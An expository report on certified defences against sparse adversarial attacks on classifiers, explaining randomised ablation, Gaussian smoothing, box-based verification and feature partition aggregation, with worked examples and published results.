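# Certified defences against sparse adversarial attacks: feature partition aggregation and related methods

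## Sparse attacks and what a certificate guarantees

A sparse adversarial attack changes a few of a machine-learning model's inputs to make it give a wrong answer. The attacker chooses which inputs to alter and may alter each by any amount within its allowed range, so a pixel can go from black to white. A certified defence pairs a model with a proof that, for a particular prediction, changing up to r inputs cannot alter the result, whichever inputs the attacker chooses. Many of these defences rely on voting. In feature partition aggregation, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) introduced in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, many models each see a separate group of the inputs, so one altered input can change at most one vote.

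Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a scanned image or "will repay" for a loan application. The input has d features, which are the units an attacker can change, such as pixels, table columns or words. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, even though the correct label has not changed.

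### Two ways to change one image

Suppose a greyscale image has 4 × 4 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Fifteen pixels have brightness 0.5 and one has 0.1, for a total of 7.6. A simple classifier labels an image "light" if its total brightness exceeds 8 and "dark" otherwise, so it labels this one dark. Adding 0.03 to every pixel brings the total to 8.08 and changes the label to light. Raising only the darkest pixel, from 0.1 to 1, also changes the label, because it brings the total to 8.5.

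| Size of the change | 0.03 added to every pixel | One pixel raised from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed (ℓ0) | 16 | 1 |
| Largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞) | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the changes (ℓ1) | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Square root of the sum of squares (ℓ2) | 0.12 | 0.9 |

A dense perturbation, such as a small change to every pixel of an image, may alter any number of features, but its ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size must stay under some limit. A sparse or ℓ0 attack, such as repainting one pixel, is limited only in the number r of features it alters. ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same. *FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on verifying neural networks, calls it a pseudonorm.

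The sparse limit also complicates the attacker's search. Averaging two permitted dense perturbations gives another permitted one, but averaging two one-pixel attacks on different pixels alters two pixels, which breaks the one-pixel limit. The set of permitted sparse perturbations is therefore non-convex, and the usual method of attack, which follows the slope of the model's error in small steps, is poorly suited to it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) points out that even a single permitted pixel change is not small, so the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the effect of the full change. Finding the smallest successful sparse attack is in general NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for all cases is known.

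### Early attacks, and sparse attacks outside images

Research on adversarial examples is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently used gradient optimisation to find adversarial examples, and one of the groups did so for deep image classifiers.

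*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an early attack that changes only a few features. The saliency-map attack computes how strongly each network output responds to each input feature, ranks the features by how much they favour the attacker's target label, and changes the highest-ranked ones. On MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, the attack made the network classify a digit as whichever other digit the attacker chose 97% of the time. It altered 4.02% of the features on average, or about 32 of 784 pixels, and took less than a second per image.

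*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) studies the extreme case, in which the attacker changes a single pixel. The attack needs only the probabilities the network outputs. It starts with 400 candidate changes, each consisting of a position and a colour, and combines them into 400 new ones. Each new candidate replaces an old one only if it does better, and the process repeats up to 100 times. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, changing one pixel in about a thousand was enough to change the predicted label for 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the images on three networks. On larger photographs from the ImageNet collection, one pixel was enough for 16% of the images on an older network, AlexNet. Most images in both collections withstood this particular search.

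In other kinds of data, an attacker may have access to only a few features. A loan applicant who overstates an income changes one column of a table. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) therefore limited their attacks on lending models to the fields that an applicant can alter. A compromised sensor corrupts only the column it supplies. Replacing a word in a text is also a sparse attack, as is altering a few frames of a video. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that counting altered features suits tables particularly well because their columns differ in type and scale. For example, a change in euros and a change of occupation have no common unit, so it makes more sense to count them as two altered columns than to add them together.

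### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack, like all the examples so far, changes the test input, which the model receives after training. A poisoning attack changes the training data. NIST describes a poisoning attack on detectors that watch for attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent measurements, so an intruder can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during training and cause them to miss the real attack later.

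In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, the trigger, in some training examples, usually with a false label, and later puts the same trigger into a test input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that read stop signs as speed limits when they carried a small sticker. Its accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. One of their triggers for handwritten digits was a single pixel, the sparsest possible. Such a trigger is hard to teach to a model, and in a later comparison, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), it needed 80 passes through the training data and a pollution rate of one half before it worked acceptably.

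A guarantee against evasion does not cover the other two attack types, because it takes the trained model as given. Bounding the number of poisoned training examples also doesn't help much if the attacker controls one sensor and can falsify one column in every row.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Attacking a defence can prove that it is vulnerable, since a successful attack produces an altered input that fools it, but a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. There are about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 8 pixels out of 784, even before choosing their brightness, so any search can test only a tiny fraction of them.

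NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound under weak attacks and fell to stronger ones, including 13 that a single study circumvented. A recent sparse example comes from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which reports tests of a CIFAR-10 network trained on examples from sPGD, a gradient-based attack. When the attacks could alter 20 pixels, the network classified about 75% of images correctly under sPGD, but 35% under Sparse-RS, a random search that ignores gradients. The network's gradients ranked the pixels in roughly reverse order of their usefulness to an attacker, so sPGD missed many successful changes within the limit.

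Niewzwaag and colleagues found a milder version in credit scoring, where training against one gradient-based attack protected well against other gradient-based attacks but poorly against random corruption. A stronger attack can also lower the estimated robustness of an unchanged model. For one MNIST network in *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025), the best earlier attack needed to alter a median of 18 pixels, while the paper's new attack needed to alter 9.

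A certificate is proved from the structure of the classifier and covers every attack within its limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Suppose the light-or-dark classifier is given an image whose sixteen pixels all have brightness 0.3, for a total of 4.8. Raising a pixel to full white adds only 0.7, so altering four pixels adds at most 2.8 and brings the total to no more than 7.6, which is still dark. This bound holds for all 1,820 ways to choose four pixels and for every brightness the attacker might give them. Altering five pixels can add 3.5 and bring the total to 8.3, so four is the exact limit for this image.

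The argument works because each pixel can contribute only a limited amount to the total. We cannot simply read off such a limit for an ordinary neural network, because its features interact through many layers and a single pixel may change the output a great deal. Much of the work on certified sparse defences involves building classifiers with a known limit.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of features an attacker must alter to change a prediction, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a certificate covers any 2 altered features and an attack succeeds with 5. The smallest successful attack then needs 3, 4 or 5, but these results don't establish which. A prediction without a certificate may still be safe, since the proof method may be too weak to show it.

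### Three measures of certified robustness

The certified radius of a prediction f(x) is the largest r for which a certificate guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ differs from x in at most r features. In the example above, it is 4. Two common measures summarise a classifier's robustness over many test inputs. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate against r altered features. Median certified robustness is the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least one half. Both definitions follow *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019).

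Here are five invented test inputs, with one mistake among them.

| Input | True label | Predicted label | Certified radius | Value for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | 0 | 0 |
| B | dog | cat | 6 | −∞ |
| C | ship | ship | 2 | 2 |
| D | frog | frog | 5 | 5 |
| E | dog | dog | 3 | 3 |

Input B has the largest radius, but the certificate proves only that its prediction is stable, and the prediction is wrong, so B doesn't count towards certified accuracy at any r. Certified accuracy is 4/5 at r = 0, where A, C, D and E count, 3/5 at r = 1 and r = 2, 2/5 at r = 3, 1/5 at r = 4 and r = 5, and zero from r = 6 onwards. The median certified robustness is 2, the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least one half. Sorting the last column gives −∞, 0, 2, 3, 5, which has the same median. If B were counted with its radius of 6 instead of −∞, the median would be 3.

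Counting mistakes as minus infinity stops a classifier from looking robust merely because its predictions rarely change. It also lowers the median sharply when accuracy is only a little above one half. For example, one of Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifiers was right on 61% of the test images. Its median certified robustness was 16 pixels over all images and 33 over the correctly classified ones.

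### Certainty and sampling

Some certificates, like the sum over sixteen pixels, are deterministic and hold without qualification. Others are probabilistic, which means they rely on random sampling and fail with a small stated probability α.

Sampling is needed when the classifier's answer depends on more cases than a computer can go through. In Levine and Feizi's method, the answer is the most common label across all random partial copies of an image. They drew 10,000 copies to estimate a lower bound on that label's share, and based the certificate on this bound. The bound is wrong with probability at most α = 0.05. This 5% is the risk of an unlucky draw, not the attacker's chance of success against a valid certificate. A test that issues 10,000 certificates at this level could in the worst case include about 500 false ones. Drawing more samples allows a smaller α. When Levine and Feizi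 repeated the calculation on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the median certified robustness did not change.

### Pixels and colour channels

A colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. This report uses Levine and Feizi's convention, which counts a pixel with all its channels as one feature, so an attacker who alters one pixel may change all three numbers. Other researchers, including Papernot and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues, count each channel separately. A CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 features under the first convention and 3,072 under the second. The two counts are the same for greyscale images.

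The difference between counting pixels and counting channel values matters when comparing certificates. A certificate for r pixels also covers any r channel values, since r values lie in at most r pixels. But a certificate for r channel values covers only r/3 pixels, rounded down, because each pixel has three channels. A radius of 12 channel values therefore covers 4 pixels, and a radius of 2 does not protect against an attacker who changes all three channels of a single pixel.

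## Why certificates for dense perturbations give little against sparse attacks

The usual certificates for neural networks cover dense perturbations. They guarantee that the prediction stays the same as long as the ℓ2 length of the change is below some bound, or no feature changes by more than some small ε. Changing one pixel is also a perturbation with a size, so a dense certificate with a large enough radius would cover sparse attacks too, but that radius would have to be very large.

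The light-or-dark classifier described above is a small example. The image has sixteen pixels at brightness 0.3, and its label changes if the total brightness rises by 3.2. The smallest change that achieves this, in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 terms, is to raise every pixel by 0.2, so the exact radii are 0.2 in ℓ∞ and 0.8 in ℓ2. Repainting one pixel white changes it by 0.7, which is outside the ℓ∞ radius but inside the ℓ2 radius. Repainting two gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.99, which is outside the ℓ2 radius as well. The ℓ∞ certificate therefore covers no pixels repainted white and the ℓ2 certificate covers one, although the true limit is four. A better proof could not enlarge either radius, because both are exact.

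### Gaussian smoothing

For large networks, the best-known source of ℓ2 certificates is randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise. It adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs a base classifier on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Let p be the share of noisy copies that receive this label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

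R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, the radius is 1.

The proof is based on the worst base classifier consistent with the observed p. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and an attacker who adds a change δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The base classifier gives the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, but we don't know where in the cloud. In the worst case, all the other labels lie on the side the cloud moves towards, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, the winning label's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. This share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

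The formula depends only on the length of δ, because the Gaussian noise is distributed the same way in every direction. It treats a large change to one pixel and a slight shift of every pixel alike if they have the same length. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any δ longer than the radius, some base classifier has the same vote shares at the original image but a different smoothed prediction after the change. No analysis of those vote shares alone can therefore extend the guarantee to longer changes, even sparse ones. Doing so would require extra knowledge about the base classifier or a different kind of randomness.

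Sampling also limits the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues estimated p from n = 100,000 noisy copies with a failure probability of α = 0.001. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), or about 0.99993, so the radius can be at most about 3.8σ.

### From an ℓ2 radius to a number of pixels

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, altering a greyscale pixel changes it by at most 1, so altering r of them moves the image by at most √r. A colour pixel has three channels that can each change by 1, so altering r colour pixels can move the image by up to √(3r). The table gives the radius a certificate needs to cover r altered pixels, and the agreement p among noisy copies needed to reach that radius at σ = 1.

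| Altered pixels r | Radius, greyscale | Agreement, greyscale | Radius, colour | Agreement, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 1.73 | 95.8% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 92.1% | 2.45 | 99.3% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 97.7% | 3.46 | 99.97% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 98.7% | 3.87 | 99.995% |
| 8 | 2.83 | 99.8% | 4.90 | 99.99995% |

At σ = 1, the standard deviation of the noise equals the whole range from black to white. To certify 8 greyscale pixels, the base classifier has to label the noisy picture correctly about 998 times in 1,000. To certify 8 colour pixels at α = 0.001, about 14 million noisy copies would all have to receive the same label.

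Weaker noise makes the picture easier to recognise but reduces the largest radius the method can certify. At σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, that radius is 0.95, so the method can't certify even one greyscale pixel against a change from black to white. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, this noise level gave the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5, which was 49%. At radius 3, which corresponds to three colour pixels, the best noise level was σ = 1, but certified accuracy was 12% and the classifier was right on only 44% of unaltered images.

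The √r rule is slightly pessimistic for some images. A mid-grey pixel can change by at most 0.5, so on an image made entirely of mid-greys a given radius would cover four times as many pixels. Handwritten digits gain little from this because their pixels are mostly pure black or white.

Much of the protection an ℓ2 radius provides is also unnecessary against a sparse attack. Changing every pixel in a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2.8. An ℓ2 certificate that covers 8 altered pixels must therefore also cover this change to the whole image and every other change of the same length.

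Recent work has improved the base classifiers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses diffusion models, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests denoisers of this kind on ImageNet with σ between 1 and 2. Better denoising raises p at a given noise level, which helps sparse certificates as well. Doubling σ at the same p doubles the certified radius, and this quadruples the number of pixels covered because the radius needed grows with the square root of that number. Covering 8 greyscale pixels takes 92.1% agreement at σ = 2, compared with 99.8% at σ = 1. But at σ = 2 the standard deviation of the noise is twice the brightness range, which makes the picture harder for the denoiser to recover.

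### The measured cost of conversion

*Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared converted ℓ2 certificates with a direct ℓ0 certificate on 500 ImageNet photographs. The direct method shows the base classifier only 1,000 randomly chosen pixels in each copy, and its certificate counts how many copies an altered pixel can affect. The table gives certified accuracy for colour pixels. Top-1 accuracy requires the correct label to be the most common, and top-3 accuracy requires it to be among the three most common.

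| Altered pixels | Top-1, converted from ℓ2 | Top-1, direct | Top-3, converted from ℓ2 | Top-3, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 63.4% | 32.6% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 62.8% | 23.2% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 61.8% | 16.0% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 61.6% | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 60.8% | 9.0% | 69.2% |

The converted figures fall by more than half between one pixel and four, while the direct ones barely change. Jia and colleagues tried five noise levels for the Gaussian method and kept the best one for each number of pixels, so a poor choice among those levels does not explain the gap.

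The top-1 figure of 0.0% at five pixels is a little misleading, though. The strongest noise tested, σ = 1, limits the certified radius to 3.81, and five colour pixels need 3.87. Even an image that the base classifier never got wrong could not be certified, and stronger noise might have raised the figure above zero. The top-3 comparison avoids this problem because a label with more than a quarter of the votes is certain to be among the top three, so it can lose more votes before the guarantee fails. At five pixels, conversion gives 9.0% and the direct method 69.2%. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 0.4% and 78.0%.

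These results compare different classifiers as well as different certificates. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) compares two certificates for the same network, which was trained on black-and-white MNIST digits with randomly flipped pixels. One certificate counted altered pixels directly. The other treated the flips as Gaussian noise rounded to black or white, and converted the ℓ2 radius to a number of pixels. Direct counting gave an average certified radius of 3.46 pixels and a certified accuracy of 35.7% at five pixels, while conversion gave 1.80 pixels and 2.1%. For a network trained on images with Gaussian noise, conversion gave an average radius of 2.38 pixels.

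Every altered pixel in this experiment changes by exactly 1, so the √r rule is not too pessimistic here. The loss instead arises because the Gaussian certificate must allow for base classifiers whose output depends on the exact noisy brightness of each pixel, whereas this network receives only black or white pixels.

Lee and colleagues' own method, which replaces values at random, certifies a number of altered channel values but still does poorly on ImageNet. When Jia and colleagues converted its radius to whole pixels, its top-1 certified accuracy at five pixels was 7.0%, compared with 60.8% for the method that hides pixels. Most of the pixel-hiding method's advantage in their table therefore comes from the input the base classifier receives, and less from the switch to ℓ0.

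### A box around all sparse attacks contains every image

Another common kind of dense certificate starts from a box, which gives each feature a range, such as its original value plus or minus ε. A verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a trained network, carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the next layer takes this range as input. The last layer gives a range for every label's score. If the predicted label's range lies entirely above every other label's range, no input in the box can change the prediction.

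The ranges are often too wide because neurons depend on the same pixels and can't all reach their extremes together. Tighter calculations take a lot of computation. On a benchmark in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), a simple linear method certified 12.31% of the images, while a much tighter method certified 86.15% but took about 329 minutes per image.

The boxes can be very small. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* introduces a method that reached a certified accuracy of 86.67% for an MNIST network at ε = 0.010, and 41.02% for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.001. A sparse attack can move a pixel by 1, which is 100 times the MNIST limit and 1,000 times the CIFAR-10 limit.

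Enlarging the box does not solve the problem. An attacker who alters one pixel may choose any pixel, so a box that covers the attack must give every pixel its full range from 0 to 1. As Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, the smallest box around all the permitted sparse attacks is the whole input space, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label could pass the test. In the sixteen-pixel example, this box allows a total brightness anywhere from 0 to 16, so the test can't certify robustness to even one altered pixel.

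A box does work when we know in advance which features the attacker can change. If a loan applicant can alter only three particular fields of a form, the verifier can give those fields their full range and hold the others fixed.

The failure comes from the shape of the set of permitted attacks. This set contains every input that differs from x in at most r features, and it is called an ℓ0 ball, although it is not round. Suppose x has three features, each limited to values between −1 and 1, and all three are 0, so that x is at the centre of a cube. If the attacker may change one feature, the ℓ0 ball consists of three line segments that cross at the centre. If the attacker may change two, it consists of three squares, one for each pair of features.

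The ball is a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of r features. Each piece has r dimensions, or 3r for colour pixels, and extends to the edge of the permitted range. The ball is non-convex because it doesn't include the space between the pieces. A box that contains all the pieces also includes that space. A separate box for each piece would avoid this, but there are usually far too many pieces to check. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also describe the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the pieces, which is much smaller than the box and helps with the exact verification of trained networks.

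In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) studied smoothing noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every possible base classifier. They proved that the noise variance in at least 99% of the features must grow in proportion to the total number of features, d. Certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞. By this route, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 1 on a 784-pixel greyscale image would take an ℓ2 radius of 28, about ten times the 2.83 required for 8 altered pixels.

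### Columns with different units

For tabular data, even the meaning of a dense radius is doubtful. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied Gaussian smoothing to language models that classify network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. The inputs are rows of port numbers, packet counts, categories and TCP flags, which are single bits in a packet's header. Li put the columns on a common scale and added noise only to those an attacker directly controls.

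A flag is either 0 or 1, and rounding turns any value above 0.5 into a 1. Li reported certified accuracy mainly at ℓ2 radii between 0.05 and 0.15, and remarked that an attacker within these limits cannot push a flag past 0.5. Li therefore considers the certificate conservative. However, a certificate of radius 0.15 does not cover an attacker who flips one flag, because that changes its value by 1.

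Larger radii are sometimes possible. At the strongest noise level, one model had a median certified radius of 1.83 on a dataset that it classified without error. The attacker controls two flags in that dataset, and flipping both is a change of length 1.41, which a radius of 1.83 covers. Conversion can therefore work when the task is easy and the attacker alters very few features.

A radius is harder to interpret for categorical features. Li numbered the categories and scaled the numbers to between 0 and 1. One dataset has three network protocols, so neighbouring protocols are 0.5 apart, and 66 types of service, so neighbouring services are about 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.15 therefore covers a switch to any service up to nine places away in the list, but no change of protocol. If the services were numbered in a different order, the same radius would cover different switches.

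Giving each category its own column of zeros and ones removes the arbitrary order, but changing a feature's category then alters two columns, and the number of columns grows. Li left out two well-known datasets because the encoding turned 48 features into 122 in one and 42 into 193 in the other, and limits defined on the original features no longer had a clear meaning.

Counting altered features, as Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend for tables, avoids these choices because a changed protocol counts as one altered feature whatever its code. But the count treats a change of one euro the same as a change of a million, and a certificate against r altered features gives no protection against slight changes to every feature. A dense certificate is still better for small measurement errors in every column.

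### Limiting the influence of each feature

Gaussian smoothing gives weak sparse certificates because every noisy copy contains the altered pixel, so one pixel can affect all the votes. By the formula above, at σ = 0.25, changing a single pixel by 1 can cut the winning label's share from 99.9% to 18% in the worst case.

Suppose instead that the base classifier is given only 45 randomly chosen pixels of a 784-pixel image at a time, as in one of Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifiers. An altered pixel appears in 5.7% (45/784) of these partial copies. The other copies are unchanged, so their votes stay the same. Altering one pixel can therefore lower the winning label's share of the vote by at most 5.7 percentage points, whatever value the attacker gives that pixel.

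The same reasoning works for any classifier that adds up votes or scores. Suppose that altering feature i by any amount, whatever the values of the other features, can reduce the winning label's lead over any rival by at most a limit cᵢ. Altering several features is equivalent to altering them one at a time, so the lead falls by at most the sum of their limits. If the lead is greater than the sum of the r largest limits, no change to r features can alter the prediction. Computing this certificate requires only sorting the limits and adding the r largest.

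The limit of four altered pixels in the sixteen-pixel image comes from the same kind of sum, since the lead is 3.2 and each altered pixel can reduce it by at most 0.7. For votes, suppose 25 models each use different features, and 18 vote for "cat" and 7 for "dog". One altered feature can change at most one vote from cat to dog, which reduces the lead of 11 by two. Five altered features therefore leave a lead of at least one, but six could reverse the result.

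This calculation does not require searching the flat pieces of the ℓ0 ball or measuring the features in a common unit, but it does require a classifier with small, known limits cᵢ. Ordinary networks rarely have such limits. The simplest way to obtain them is to let each vote depend on only part of the input, which usually makes the individual votes less accurate.

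## Randomised ablation: voting over random subsets of features

Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation classifies an image from many partial copies. Each copy keeps e of the d pixels, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a symbol that means "no information". A base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label is the final answer.

Suppose an input has six features and each copy shows two of them. There are 15 such copies, and each feature appears in five. If 13 copies vote "cat" and 2 vote "dog", an attacker who alters one feature can switch at most five votes, so "cat" still wins by 8 to 7. If only 12 copies voted "cat", the attacker might reverse the result to 7 against 8, so a certificate against one altered feature requires at least 13 votes. If the attacker alters two features, at least one of them appears in nine of the 15 copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot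 be certified.

### The proof

Let p(x) be the share of all ablated copies of x that receive a particular label, and let x′ be a version of x with r altered features. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m items out of n. Of the C(d, e) copies, C(d−r, e) show none of the altered features. These copies are the same for x and x′, so the base classifier labels them the same way. The altered features appear in the remaining copies, whose share is

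Δ = 1 − C(d−r, e) / C(d, e).

Before the attack, the label's share is p(x) = u + v, where u comes from the unaffected copies and v from the affected ones. After the attack, it is p(x′) = u + v′. Both v and v′ lie between 0 and Δ, so p(x) and p(x′) differ by at most Δ.

The proof does not depend on how far the attacker moves each feature or on how the base classifier works. It also applies to text, where words can be masked. The copies can instead keep a fixed shape, such as a block of pixels, which is useful against patch attacks.

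In the simplest certificate, the winning label has a vote share p and keeps its majority after the attack if p − Δ > 1/2. A second version also uses the share q of the strongest rival. In the worst case the winner loses Δ and the rival gains Δ, so the winner is safe if p − q > 2Δ.

Levine and Feizi's best MNIST classifier kept e = 45 of the d = 784 pixels in each ablated copy of an image. The probability that a copy contains none of eight altered pixels is 739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777, or about 0.62. The probability Δ that it contains at least one is therefore about 0.38, so the top label needs about 88% of the votes to certify the prediction against changes to eight pixels. For nine pixels, it needs 91.4%. At twelve pixels Δ exceeds one half, so this classifier could certify at most eleven, even if every copy received the same label.

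Each altered pixel appears in 5.7% of the copies. Multiplying this by eight gives 46%, more than the 38% in the formula, because it counts copies that show two or more altered pixels more than once. The formula counts each of these copies once, since each has only one vote.

### Hidden pixels and random samples

The base classifier has to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore gave the network two numbers for each greyscale pixel, its brightness s and the inverse 1 − s, so white is (1, 0) and black is (0, 1). The two numbers add up to 1 for every visible pixel, while a hidden pixel is (0, 0). Colour pixels get six numbers instead of three. Levine and Feizi trained the network on ablated images with the same number of visible pixels as in the test.

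There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, so no computer can count all the votes. Levine and Feizi's procedure first labels 1,000 random copies to find the likely winner. It then labels 10,000 new copies to calculate the lower bound on the winner's share, with α = 0.05. Reusing the first sample would overestimate the share of a label that won it by luck. To certify eight pixels on MNIST, roughly 8,840 of the 10,000 copies must receive the winning label.

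The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that counts the votes from every possible ablated copy of an image. A working system counts votes from only a sample of copies, so it can occasionally return a different label from the ideal classifier's. It also abstains when the vote counts for the top two labels are too close to separate. With 45 visible pixels, it abstained on 0.45% of the MNIST test images.

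Certifying one image in this way takes 11,000 runs of the network. Numbers of this order are still normal for certificates based on random copies. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used between 2,000 and 10,000 runs per image for their full certificates and proposed a substitute that needs fewer. They calibrate a simple test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold, against the full certificate on a few hundred inputs. Deciding whether to approve a new image then takes a single run, but finding its label still takes another 50.

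The substitute gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the average rate at which the system approves an input whose label an attacker has changed, but it guarantees nothing about any particular input. Zargarbashi and colleagues set this limit at 5% in their main tests. For small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs, the share of inputs approved fell from 70% with the full certificate to 56% with the substitute. They tested the idea on Gaussian noise and on edits to text, but not on ablation. Feature partition aggregation avoids sampling because its groups of features are fixed.

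### The original results

The table shows Levine and Feizi's 2019 results for the setting with the highest median certified robustness on each dataset. The last two columns follow from the formula for Δ.

| Dataset | Visible pixels | Accuracy | Median certified robustness | Votes needed at that radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 | 87.8% | 11 |
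| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 | 91.4% | 9 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 | 77.5% | 34 |

Ablation reduced accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits, but by about 15 percentage points on the photographs in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Comparable unprotected networks correctly classified 93.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and 76.2% of the ImageNet images.

On ImageNet, the median certified radius among correctly classified images was 33 pixels, just below the method's maximum of 34. At least half of these images therefore had nearly unanimous votes. A better base classifier could hardly have enlarged these radii, so it would mainly have helped by classifying more images correctly.

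On CIFAR-10, part of the weakness came from overfitting. With 75 visible pixels, the network correctly labelled 99.3% of the ablated training images but only 74.1% of the ablated test images. It had memorised the training images even though the same pattern of hidden pixels would almost never occur twice. Voting raised test accuracy to 78.3%. A larger network reached 75.2% without voting, but Levine and Feizi kept the smaller one because each image had to be run through the network so many times.

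They also attacked the MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, which uses only a model's outputs. On 275 test images, the attack had to alter a median of 31 pixels to make the classifier give a wrong answer or abstain. It needed 9 against an ordinary network and 22 against the best earlier defence in the comparison. The median number of pixels that an ideal attacker would need lies between the certified 8 and the observed 31.

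### How many pixels to show

Showing more pixels makes each copy easier to recognise, but it also lets each altered pixel affect more votes. The MNIST results show this trade-off.

| Visible pixels e | Accuracy | Votes needed to certify 8 pixels | Largest possible radius | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 59.8% | 52 | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 68.8% | 26 | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 87.8% | 11 | 8 |
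| 100 | 98.8% | impossible | 5 | 4 |

With 10 visible pixels, 59.8% of the votes would be enough to certify eight altered pixels, but the base classifier has too little information to reach even that share on most images. As e grows, agreement among the copies at first rises faster than the share needed for a certificate, and the median radius peaks at e = 40 and e = 45. By then most copies already receive the right label, so more pixels can add little agreement, while the share needed keeps rising. Accuracy on unaltered images improves throughout.

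The best e depends on which images we want to protect. On ImageNet, showing only e = 500 pixels gave a median certified robustness of 0, mainly because accuracy was just 52.8%. Among correctly classified images, the median was 63 pixels, compared with 33 at e = 1,000 and 16 at e = 2,000. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes more generally that the median describes only a small part of the certified accuracy curve.

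### Hiding pixels or replacing them at random

Lee and colleagues worked on a related method at the same time. Their method keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random from the permitted range. The base classifier therefore receives a complete but noisy image, with no indication of which values are genuine.

Lee and colleagues' results correspond to a median certified robustness of 4 pixels on MNIST, compared with 8 for ablation, even though their images contained only black and white pixels. On ImageNet, their median was a single channel value, compared with 16 whole pixels for ablation.

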